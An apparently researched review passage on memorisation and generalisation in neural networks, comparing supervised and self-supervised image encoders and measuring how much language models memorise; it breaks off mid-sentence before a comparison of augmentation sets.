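In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much a supervised network can memorise. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs with random ones and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result. A network with 1.6 million weights learned every random label, but it classified 9.8% of new photographs correctly, about the same as guessing among ten categories. The same network trained on the true labels also got every training photograph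 right, and it classified 86% of new ones correctly. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

Perfect training accuracy therefore does not guarantee accuracy on new photographs. The experiment also undermines a standard explanation of generalisation, that a learner generalises because it can represent only a limited set of functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, a learner limited in that way would have made many errors on the random labels. Penalties on large weights do not explain the network's 86% accuracy either, because it was trained without them. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new photographs fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. The networks apparently learned the pattern in the correct labels and memorised the random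 ones.

### Labels that reach only a small classifier

When a self-supervised encoder is frozen, the labels affect only the linear classifier on top. *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) repeated the random-label test on such classifiers. The classifier fitted 22% of the random labels on CIFAR-10 with a SimCLR encoder, and 18% with AMDIM, another contrastive method. With the true labels, the SimCLR classifier reached 94% accuracy on the training photographs and 92% on new ones.

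The small classifier has little capacity to memorise labels. If the representation has 2,048 numbers, a linear classifier for ten categories has about 20,000 weights, too few to fit 50,000 arbitrary labels.

To see where the remaining difference between training and test accuracy comes from, Bansal and colleagues train the classifier twice. The first run uses the correct labels. Before the other run, they replace a small share η of the labels, usually 5%, with random ones. They always score predictions against the correct labels, even for examples that had a wrong label in training. With Train and Test for the accuracies after the clean run, Train(η) for accuracy on the whole training set after the noisy run, and Wrong(η) for accuracy on just the mislabelled examples,

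$$\text{Train} - \text{Test} = \underbrace{\text{Train} - \text{Train}(\eta)}_{\text{robustness}} + \underbrace{\text{Train}(\eta) - \text{Wrong}(\eta)}_{\text{memorisation}} + \underbrace{\text{Wrong}(\eta) - \text{Test}}_{\text{rationality}}$$

The left side is the generalisation gap. The robustness gap is the accuracy lost on the training set because of the noise. The memorisation gap is large if the classifier repeats the wrong labels it was given. The rationality gap is positive if the classifier does better on a training photograph with a wrong label than on a photograph that was not in the training set. This would be odd, because a wrong label should not help more than no label.

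The equation always holds, because the middle terms cancel. Bansal and colleagues count any negative gap as zero, which turns the sum into an upper limit on the generalisation gap. An example with made-up accuracies for ten categories shows how it works:

| | Frozen encoder and linear classifier | Network that fits every label |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 90% | 100% |
| Train(η) | 89% | 95.5% |
| Wrong(η) | 86% | 0% |
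| Test | 85% | 85% |
| Robustness gap | 1 | 4.5 |
| Memorisation gap | 3 | 95.5 |
| Rationality gap | 1 | 0 (from −85) |
| Upper limit | 5 | 100 |
| Generalisation gap | 5 | 15 |

The network that fits every label repeats all the wrong ones, so the upper limit on its gap between training and test accuracy is 100 points, which is consistent with any test accuracy. For the frozen encoder, the limit equals the actual gap.

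The measured values, in percentage points, resemble the left-hand column for the best encoders:

| Data and encoder | Robustness | Memorisation | Rationality | Generalisation gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, AMDIM | 2.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 87.4% |
| ImageNet, SimCLRv2 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 11.0 | 76.7% |
| The same, with ten distorted copies per photograph | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 77.2% |
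| ImageNet, BigBiGAN | 3.1 | 25.2 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 50.2% |

Memorisation was usually the largest of the three, and Bansal and colleagues prove a limit on it. With n training examples,

$$\text{memorisation gap} \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

where C measures how much information about the label errors gets into the classifier's predictions. The size of the encoder does not appear. The encoder finished training before anyone added the errors, so information about them can reach the predictions only through the small classifier.

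In practice the guarantee is loose. With 50,000 examples and 5% noise, a limit of 10 points requires C to be less than four bits. Describing 20,000 weights takes far more than that, so Bansal and colleagues estimated C from repeated noisy runs instead. This gave a limit of about 16 points for the SimCLR classifier in the table, whose actual gap was 2 points. For SimCLRv2 with distorted copies, the limit was 48 points and the actual gap was 0.6.

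The proof also puts no limit on the rationality gap. Bansal and colleagues describe an encoder that gives an excellent representation of every training photograph and a row of zeros for anything else. A linear classifier on top would have high training accuracy and a small memorisation gap, but would do no better than guessing on new photographs. The encoder has memorised its whole training set, and the resulting drop in accuracy falls entirely within the rationality gap. That gap was small in their experiments, which rules out such an extreme case, but the encoders could still have memorised some of their training data.

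### What image encoders keep from single photographs

Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, looked for memorisation in the encoder itself. They trained two encoders in the same way on separate parts of ImageNet. They then took a photograph from one encoder's training set, cut out a piece of background without the main object, and found the photographs in a third, labelled part of ImageNet with the most similar representations.

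In one case the piece showed only water, and the full photograph showed a dam. The encoder that had trained on the photograph placed the piece near pictures of dams, while the other encoder placed it near sea turtles and submarines. Water appears in many kinds of scenes, so the first encoder must have stored a connection between this particular water and this particular dam. If both encoders had placed the piece near dams, an ordinary correlation, such as concrete in the background, could have explained the result.

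For VICReg, only the encoder that had trained on the photograph identified the object in more than 15% of cases. The reverse, where only the encoder that hadn't trained on it succeeded, can happen only by chance and occurred in under 5%, so Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set. It also stored some details that the labels don't include. Given only the background of a badger photograph, it retrieved European badgers when the missing animal was European and American badgers when it was American, although ImageNet has a single category for both.

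As training increased from 250 to 1,000 passes through the data, Meehan and colleagues' memorisation score tripled, while the difference between the linear probe's training and test accuracy changed by only a few points. An encoder can therefore remember many individual photographs even when the final classifier has a small generalisation gap.

Meehan and colleagues found that every self-supervised method they tested except BYOL memorised more than a supervised network trained with the same augmentations. But the scores ranged from about 8 to 33 points, partly because of settings that hardly affected accuracy. They also measured these scores on the output of a small final network that engineers normally discard after pretraining. The part that engineers keep scored lower, though Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training photographs from it.

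Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, measured memorisation of each photograph by how much more similarly an encoder represented distorted versions of the photograph if it had trained on it. As in supervised learning, unusual photographs scored highest. But different self-supervised methods memorised more similar sets of photographs to each other than to supervised networks, which is some evidence that the two kinds of training treat individual examples differently.

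Wang and colleagues then removed the 20,000 most memorised photographs from a masked autoencoder's ImageNet training data. Linear-probe accuracy fell from 69.9% to 66.5%, compared with 67.6% after removing 20,000 at random. They conclude that encoders need memorisation to generalise. But the extra loss of about one point could also arise because removing unusual photographs leaves less varied training data. In their other test, they penalised the encoder for matching versions of a photograph too closely. This lowered both memorisation and accuracy, but the penalty works directly against the goal of self-supervised training. They also found that memorisation kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, so at least some of it brought no benefit.

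More recent results are consistent with this. *Captured by Captions* (2025) studied CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, and reduced its memorisation without losing performance.

### How much language models memorise

Next-token prediction has no separate labels to randomise, so the closest equivalent of Zhang and colleagues' experiment is to train a language model on random tokens. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues did this in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), using small models of up to 20 million parameters. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information and no pattern to learn. They measured how much a model had memorised as the number of bits saved by using it to encode the sequences.

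The models memorised small collections completely. With larger collections, the total amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Learning from unlabelled data therefore does not in itself prevent a model from memorising noise.

The figure depends on how researchers measure it. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) discusses work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) estimates 0.5 to 1 bit. In all these experiments, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

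Nguyen and colleagues also found that memorising noise can teach a model something reusable. Halfway through training, they replaced all the random sequences with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, but the models learned the new sequences much faster than they had learned the old ones, and the largest one-layer model memorised some after a single presentation. One part of the network had learned to pass on which sequence it was reading, and this worked for any sequence. Random labels can have a similar effect on image classifiers. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pretraining on random labels sometimes helped a network learn from new photographs, and sometimes hindered it because its later layers had become too specialised.

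Ordinary text has patterns, so a model can lower its loss by generalising as well as by memorising. For example, a model that correctly continues "2 + 2 =" may be able to add. To measure memorisation alone, Morris and colleagues subtracted what a larger reference model, trained on much more text, could already predict. As they increased the amount of training text, the models memorised more until they reached their capacity, and performance on new text improved only after that. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage has to use what passages have in common. In their largest collections, with all duplicates removed, the models reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never trained on.

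The results look different for real training collections, which contain duplicates. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books, though memorisation varied widely between books and models. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, gave 20 open models 32 tokens from their own training data and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The rate of exact matches rose with model size within each family, but differed by up to a hundred times between families, reaching nearly 10% for StarCoder, which trained only on computer code. More capable models did not always memorise a larger share. For example, OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which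 the researchers attribute to its larger training collection.

Such tests probably underestimate memorisation because they count only exact copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model had no measurable chance of reproducing one passage word for word, but an 86% chance of reproducing it with at most five small changes.

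### A smaller gap and better accuracy

The claim that learning without labels generalises better can mean that the generalisation gap is smaller or that accuracy on new data is higher. Bansal and colleagues' results support the claim about the gap but provide much less evidence about accuracy. When they gave the classifier ten distorted copies of each ImageNet photograph, the gap shrank from 11 points to less than 1, mostly because training accuracy fell. Test accuracy rose by only half a point. They also cite a SimCLRv2 encoder that reached 79.8% on ImageNet, while supervised training of the same architecture reached 80.5%.

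The proof that the memorisation gap is small also doesn't depend on self-supervision. It requires only that the encoder be fixed before the label errors appear, so it would apply equally to an encoder trained on somebody else's labels for other photographs, or to one with random weights. It no longer applies if an engineer fine-tunes the whole network, because the labels can then change every weight.

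Unlabelled data may still help generalisation because there is so much of it. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or one part in 2,000, so it would have to learn general patterns to predict most of the rest. People could not label that much text, but if they could, a supervised network would also have to learn general patterns. More data does not always reduce memorisation, though. Meehan and colleagues found that VICReg's memorisation score stayed about the same when they increased its training set from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs.

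## Networks trained on the same images with and without labels

A direct way to find out what labels contribute is to train two networks of the same architecture on the same photographs, one with labels and one without. If nothing else changes, any difference between the networks should come from the training targets. But researchers rarely change only the targets. Self-supervised methods usually also use stronger augmentations, longer training and a projector, a small network placed between the encoder and the loss during pretraining and discarded afterwards. A difference between two published models could therefore come from any of these changes or from the targets.

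Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for 12 broad groups of ImageNet categories in the representations of two vision transformers. They detected 9 groups in DINOv2, a self-supervised successor to DINO, and 11 in a supervised network. They write that the two models differ only in training objective, but DINOv2 was also trained on a different and much larger collection of photographs. The result therefore doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

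### Similar in the middle, different at the end

Researchers cannot compare two representations number by number, because two networks may store the same features in a different order. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the similarities between inputs instead. For each network, it builds a table of how similar the representation of every photograph is to that of every other, and then centres the table by removing the row and column averages. With K and L for the two centred tables,

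$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is 1 when both networks arrange the photographs the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 when the arrangements have nothing in common.

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare SimCLR with supervised training on CIFAR-10. They trained three ResNet-50 networks with each method. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network made of 16 blocks, each of which adds a change to the representation it receives. The two methods produced similar accumulated representations at corresponding depths through most of the network, but beyond the earliest layers, individual blocks made dissimilar changes.

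The representations diverged quickly in the last few blocks. To see what each network was learning there, Grigg and colleagues distorted every test photograph in two random ways and compared the representations of the two versions. SimCLR's representations became less sensitive to distortion with depth, especially near the end. The supervised network's representations became more sensitive until the last group of blocks, where they became slightly less so. A classifier only has to assign both versions to the same category, so its representation can retain information about how the photograph was cropped.

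Grigg and colleagues also compared each representation with a table that records only which photographs share a category. The match improved with depth in both networks, but much faster in the final layers of the supervised one. Contrastive training therefore moved the representation towards the categories without using labels. Supervised training, however, did not produce SimCLR's insensitivity to distortion.

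As is common in such comparisons, the networks differed in more than whether they used labels. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through the data with strong distortions, and the supervised ones for 300 passes with only crops and flips. Each network was also tested with its own kind of distortion. A supervised network trained on recoloured photographs might have become less sensitive to colour. These differences cast less doubt on the similarity of the middle layers, which appeared despite them.

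### Close to one kind of supervision

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, made a better-controlled comparison between ordinary contrastive training and NSCL, the supervised loss that uses labels only to remove mistaken negatives. They gave both networks the same starting weights, batches, augmentations and projector. They also trained networks with cross-entropy and with the usual supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together all photographs that share a label.

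After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, the contrastive network had a CKA of 0.87 with the NSCL network and 0.043 with the usual supervised contrastive network.

The high score is less surprising given how little NSCL uses the labels. In a batch of 1,024 photographs from 200 categories, about five others share a given photograph's label, so NSCL removes only about one negative in 200. The usual supervised contrastive loss uses the labels much more, directly pulling each category into a tight cluster.

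The two scores also limit how similar the supervised networks can be to each other. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables. A score of 0.87 corresponds to about 30 degrees and 0.043 to about 88, so the NSCL and supervised contrastive networks must be at least 58 degrees apart, for a CKA of at most 0.53. These two networks were trained with the same labels on the same photographs, yet their representations are less similar than those of NSCL and the network trained without labels. Contrastive learning can therefore fairly be called "approximately supervised" only if "supervised" means NSCL.

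Linear probes give a different picture, because they measure what a classifier can read from a representation, and CKA measures how the representation is arranged:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no labels | 90.2% | 65.7% | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| NSCL | 94.1% | 68.4% | 72.6% | 45.8% |
| Supervised contrastive | 94.7% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 48.7% |
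| Cross-entropy | 93.4% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 52.6% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the supervised contrastive network was only 4 points more accurate than the contrastive one, even though their arrangements were almost unrelated. NSCL takes only a small amount of information from the labels, but on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 categories, that information raised accuracy by 7 points over contrastive training. NSCL was therefore closer in accuracy to the other supervised methods than to contrastive training.

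Luthra and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the contrastive and NSCL representations can drift apart. Let Σ be each network's table of similarities, η the step size, B the batch size and τ the temperature. A training step can add a new difference of at most $\eta\Delta/(\tau\sqrt{B})$, because the two losses use slightly different negatives. It can also enlarge the existing difference by a factor of at most $1 + \eta/(2\tau^2 B)$. Compounding these over the whole of training gives, with high probability,

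$$\left\|\Sigma_{\text{contrastive}} - \Sigma_{\text{NSCL}}\right\| \;\le\; \exp\!\left(\frac{S}{2\tau^2 B}\right)\frac{S\,\Delta}{\tau\sqrt{B}}$$

where S is the sum of all the step sizes. Δ shrinks as the number of categories grows, but it contains the same factor $e^{2/\tau}$ as the bound on the losses.

The exponential makes this limit very loose. At τ = 1, with the batch size and step sizes from the experiments, the exponential alone would pass a trillion within 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, although every entry in the tables lies between −1 and 1. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can become useless after the first few passes of large-scale training. The theorem also describes a simplified procedure that adjusts the similarities directly instead of through a network's weights. Like the bound on the losses, the theorem would hold for random groups of photographs.

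The theorem predicted trends better. As it implies, the contrastive and NSCL networks were more alike when training used more categories or a higher temperature. But they became less alike when training continued far beyond 1,000 passes, so the score of 0.87 does not show that the two methods converge.

The weights diverged much sooner. In one comparison, the two networks' weights had moved in nearly unrelated directions, 85.7 degrees apart, while the directions of their representations of one category were only 27.8 degrees apart. The difference in weights is weak evidence that the networks learned differently, because very different weights can compute the same thing. For example, swapping two units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the output.

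*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a survey of 64 vision models, suggests that the objective matters beyond these small experiments. It tested whether two models that represent one set of images similarly also represent other sets similarly. This held most reliably for pairs of self-supervised models and least reliably for pairs that included a supervised model, while architecture and size mattered less. The survey proposes that supervised features fit the training categories too closely to carry over to other images. But it did not control for training data, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were supervised. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations.

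### The same mistakes

Two networks can represent photographs differently and still behave alike. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared the behaviour of eight contrastive networks with that of 24 supervised ones. The contrastive networks included three sizes of SimCLR, and all eight had a linear classifier on top that was trained with ImageNet's labels.

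The study measured whether two networks fail on the same images using error consistency, a score that corrects for chance. If two networks are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 68% of images. If they are both right or both wrong on 84%, the score is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Scores between self-supervised and supervised networks were as high as scores between networks within either group. The two groups also failed in a similar way on noisy images, where each network increasingly gave a single answer. That answer was "knife" for a supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for three of the contrastive networks.

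Geirhos and colleagues also used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Most networks, both supervised and self-supervised, usually named the texture. SimCLR did so less often, in 58% to 61% of its decisions, but one supervised network, Inception-V3, matched it at 61%. SimCLR was also much better than the other self-supervised networks at recognizing images with some distortions, including random noise and low contrast. Geirhos and colleagues left open whether this came from its objective or its augmentations.

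Later work has questioned the texture test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the usual conclusion. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that the test measures which cue a network prefers but not how well it uses each one. A network that uses both shape and texture well can get the same score as one that uses both poorly. The paper measured use directly and found that training with mixed augmentations improved the use of both cues, which the older score had obscured.

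Dropping the labels does not by itself remove the preference for texture, as measured by the older score. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025), the contrastive method RelfCL improved on several others, but its networks still chose shape less than half the time. A version of the training that emphasised object shape strengthened the preference for shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) found a similar effect in supervised networks when the images were changed to imitate the development of human vision, and extended the result to SimCLR and BYOL. The images and the design of the training seem to affect this preference more than the labels do.

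### Snow, cartoons and deliberate attacks

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tested robustness to more realistic changes. They used an image generator to add 14 kinds of change to pictures of ImageNet categories, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, and increased each one gradually. Their score divides the rise in a network's error by the rise for AlexNet, an early image classifier, so lower is better. These six networks have the same basic architecture, a vision transformer of one size:

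| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, standard recipe | 0.926 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.732 |
| Supervised, with ImageNet-21k first | 0.722 |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive) | 0.669 |
| DINO | 0.636 |
| Supervised, modern recipe (DeiT3) | 0.610 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. DINO and MoCo v3 beat the network trained on the larger labelled collection, although the masked autoencoder did not. But a supervised network had the best score of the six. Lower scores are better, and replacing the standard supervised recipe with a modern one lowered the score by 0.316, compared with 0.290 for replacing it with DINO. The standard network's weakness therefore comes at least partly from its recipe, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the labels. All the self-supervised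 networks were also fine-tuned with labels before the test.

Adversarial attacks are a harsher test, in which an algorithm calculates small changes to an image that are designed to cause an error. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked seven self-supervised ResNet-50 networks and a supervised one, and described the self-supervised networks as generally more robust on ImageNet. The supervised network lost 55% of its accuracy, compared with 46% for MoCo v3, 48% for BYOL, 55% for DINO and 57% for SwAV, a method based on clustering. But because the supervised network started with the highest accuracy, it still classified more attacked images correctly than DINO, SwAV or SimCLR.

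Self-supervised methods differed from one another by more than their average advantage over supervised learning. The first, second and third versions of MoCo, which all learn without labels, lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy under attack. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the second version's improvement to its projector, but note that they could not fully control the augmentations because they used publicly released models.

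The advantage also depends on how engineers use the encoder. When they froze it and added a linear classifier for other image collections, attacks cost the supervised network 60% of its accuracy and MoCo v3 51%. The difference was much smaller when they fine-tuned the whole network. When the task was to outline objects, every network lost between 73% and 78%, perhaps because the attacks exploited the parts added for that task.

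A more practical advantage is that engineers can adapt a network to new conditions without labelling anything. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) trained copies of a network on unlabelled, corrupted photographs and averaged the copies' weights. The training and test photographs came from the same corrupted collections but did not overlap. This extra training improved results by 3.5% on one collection and 7% on another. Supervised training on the same photographs, with labels, might have helped as much.

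### Why supervised features transferred less well

In the early 2020s, self-supervised encoders often did better than supervised ones on tasks they had not trained for. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO, notes that its frozen features beat supervised baselines at finding similar images, detecting copies and tracking objects through a video. This was puzzling because it is not obvious why the extra information in labels should make a network's features less useful.

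The advantage is largest when the encoder stays frozen. In Çağatan and colleagues' tests without attacks, a linear classifier on the supervised encoder reached 73.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and one on MoCo v3 reached 80.2%. After fine-tuning, the supervised network reached 82.6% and the self-supervised ones between 83.9% and 84.7%. Fine-tuning therefore quickly recovered much of what the supervised representation seemed to lack.

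Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, traced the difference to the projector. They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on 652 ImageNet categories, mostly living things, then used linear probes to test the features from each of the five stages on the other 348 categories, which are man-made objects. Through the first four stages, the supervised network's features were more useful for the new categories than those of BYOL or MoCo. At the fifth stage, the supervised network and the first version of MoCo got worse, while BYOL and the second version of MoCo continued to improve. Only the two that improved had a projector after the fifth stage.

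Wang and colleagues then added projectors to the networks that lacked them and removed BYOL's. After 300 passes through the data, accuracy on the new categories was:

| Training | Without projector | With projector |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| BYOL | 39.0% | 62.3% |
| MoCo, first version | 54.1% | 59.2% |

Adding a projector had a much larger effect than removing the labels. BYOL, a self-supervised method, appears to beat supervised training by 8 points when only BYOL has a projector, as was usual, but supervised training is ahead by 2 when both have one. The pattern was similar on 12 other image collections, from chest X-rays to sketches, where a projector raised the supervised network's average from 75.9% to 81.7%.

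A projector helps because the layers closest to the loss become specialised in the training task, and engineers discard the projector after training. Without one, the specialised layers are part of the encoder they keep. Supervised training then makes the encoder represent photographs of the same category more alike, which discards differences that another task might need. Wang and colleagues found that the supervised network's accuracy on new categories rose for about 210 passes and then fell, even as the network kept getting better at separating its training categories. The same specialisation could explain why Grigg and colleagues' networks diverged mainly in their last blocks, and why the later layers of networks trained to predict rotation were worse at recognising objects.

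Labels still made training less dependent on augmentations. When Wang and colleagues removed augmentations one at a time, BYOL's accuracy dropped, but the supervised network with a projector hardly changed in accuracy. As in the experiments with fog, a network can learn from labels which differences to ignore, whereas BYOL depends on the augmentations for this.

In *No Reason for No Supervision*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022) gave a supervised network a projector and DINO's mixture of large and small crops. They also replaced the classifier's learned weights with running averages of each category's representations. The resulting ResNet-50 did better than DINO on ImageNet and on the average of 13 other tasks. They found that the projector's design controlled a trade-off between performance on ImageNet and on the other tasks. With a design that favoured ImageNet, their network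 matched one of the best supervised networks of the time on ImageNet and still transferred better.

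## Experiments that vary the images and the augmentations

Comparisons between supervised and self-supervised networks usually keep the photographs fixed and change the training. Other experiments keep a self-supervised method fixed and change the photographs or the augmentations. They test whether a method that needs no labels still depends on human guidance. That guidance could come from how people take the photographs, which ones they select for a collection, and how they choose to have a program distort them.

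### Photographers, curators and designers

Lao (2026), in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, argues that much of the human supervision remains when the labels are removed. Photographers choose what to put in the middle of the frame, curators choose which pictures belong in a collection, and the designer of the training method chooses which changes to an image the encoder should ignore. If a photographer puts a fox in the middle of the frame, two crops of the picture will probably both show parts of the fox, so an encoder that matches the crops can learn something about foxes without the label "fox".

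These choices affect even collections that nobody has filtered. When Lao searched Google Images for "tiger" and "cup", the tigers were mostly centred and in standard poses, and many of the cups had their handles on the right. A model trained on such pictures may seem to have discovered that the world consists of separate objects, even though people had arranged the pictures to show it that way.

Lao's argument is easier to test than Hernandez-Garcia's claim that all prior knowledge is supervision, because Lao names specific decisions that an experimenter can change. Lao agrees with critics that nothing can learn without assumptions, but argues that researchers should therefore state them, since otherwise nobody can tell why a method works or where it will fail. Lao also accepts that it is often sensible to exploit people's habits, and that some useful assumptions have nothing to do with human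 preferences. For example, a program can pick out objects in a video because they move independently of their surroundings. Lao warns those who care only about performance that good results may not carry over to other kinds of data. Lao asks only that researchers disclose their pretrained models, augmentations and rules for selecting data in their papers.

Lao's team also checked by hand the 287 papers with "unsupervised" in their titles that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, published between 2020 and 2025. A growing share relied on a model that somebody else had pretrained, and much of that reliance was on a few families of models, including DINO, CLIP and MoCo. A method that seems to find objects without supervision may therefore get that ability from the photographs used to train DINO. The team recorded only whether papers relied on such models, so the survey does not show how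 often a method's ability comes from the pretraining data.

### Whole scenes and single objects

Lao supports the argument with a graph of linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for models from the DINO family. Accuracy rises with the amount of object-centred training data, but drops when a larger collection includes more generic photographs. Lao thinks accuracy drops because the training keeps matching crops that no longer show the same thing. But ImageNet is itself object-centred, so training on generic photographs, which are less like the test images, could also lower the score whatever the method.

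Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, tested the effect of framing more directly. In a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a chair and another a table. Contrastive learning then makes their representations more alike, which should make it harder to tell chairs from tables. Purushwalkam and Gupta trained the second version of MoCo on three sets of roughly 120,000 images. One contained everyday scenes from a collection called COCO, another contained single objects cut out of those scenes, and the third was a tenth of ImageNet. They then trained simple classifiers on the frozen encoders and tested them on ImageNet and on Pascal, a collection of ordinary photographs, which they used both whole and cut into single objects:

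| Training images | Pascal, whole photographs | Pascal, single objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, whole scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 | 33.6 |
| COCO, single objects | 59.6 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

The Pascal columns give average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't. The ImageNet column gives percentage accuracy.

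Training on single objects improved the recognition of single objects by about 3 points, as Purushwalkam and Gupta had predicted, but lowered results on whole photographs by about 5 points. They suggest that a network can do better on whole photographs by learning which objects occur together. A network that confuses sofas with televisions can still score well if most living rooms contain both. The cut-out objects also contained fewer pixels and less variety, which could explain the drop instead.

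The results in the ImageNet column are relevant to Lao's graph. Cutting out the objects raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, while training on ImageNet's own photographs raised it by 5. At least in this experiment, most of the advantage of training on ImageNet came from something other than having one object in each picture. The cut-outs also relied on annotation by people, who had marked where the objects were in the COCO scenes.

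Video can replace some of this human guidance, because objects in a video turn, move and pass behind each other without anyone designing a distortion. Purushwalkam and Gupta divided video frames into regions, tracked each region automatically over at least 40 frames, and trained the encoder to match each region's earlier and later appearances as well as the usual distorted versions. The encoder reached 36.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 30.3% for the same method trained on separate frames, and its representations changed less when an object was viewed from another side. Matching whole frames instead of regions gave 29.3%, so the improvement depended on tracking parts of the scene.

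### Learning from a single photograph

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, went much further and reduced the collection to one image. They cropped, rotated, rescaled and recoloured it until they had about 1.28 million training images, as many as ImageNet contains. They used these to train AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and put a linear probe on each layer. One of their methods was DeepCluster, which alternates between grouping images by their representations and training the network to predict the groups. Its accuracy on ImageNet was:

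| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| One photograph, DeepCluster | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| ImageNet, DeepCluster | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| ImageNet, with labels | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

One photograph was about as useful as a million for training the first two layers, which respond to edges and patches of colour found in almost any detailed picture. The deeper layers needed many more images, and Asano and colleagues concluded that even millions of unlabelled ones could not bring these layers up to the level of supervised training. That was true of the methods of 2019, but within a few years contrastive learning and self-distillation had closed most of the gap.

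With only one image, nearly all the learning depended on the augmentations. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a network trained on identical copies of one image reached 47.8% accuracy at its fourth layer, compared with 47.3% for a network with random weights. The full set of augmentations raised this to 63.5%. Asano and colleagues describe augmentation as a prior, an assumption about what natural images look like, a view close to Lao's account of the designer's role.

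Asano and colleagues also describe the habit of taking photographs upright as "a form of implicit data labelling". Rotation prediction relies on this habit, which a network cannot learn from a single picture. With this method, accuracy at the fifth layer rose from 21.9% with one photograph to 29.4% with a thousand and 36.5% with all of ImageNet, although a larger collection could also help in other ways. Not all of the signal comes from photographers' habits. A photograph gave better results than a drawing, and Asano and colleagues think that light and shadow, even in small patches, show which way is up.

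### Training with fewer hand-made distortions

Later experiments on a much larger scale suggest that the designer's choices matter less than they used to. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, trained vision transformers with DINOv2's method, which combines DINO's self-distillation with a form of masked prediction. They compared four sets of augmentations:

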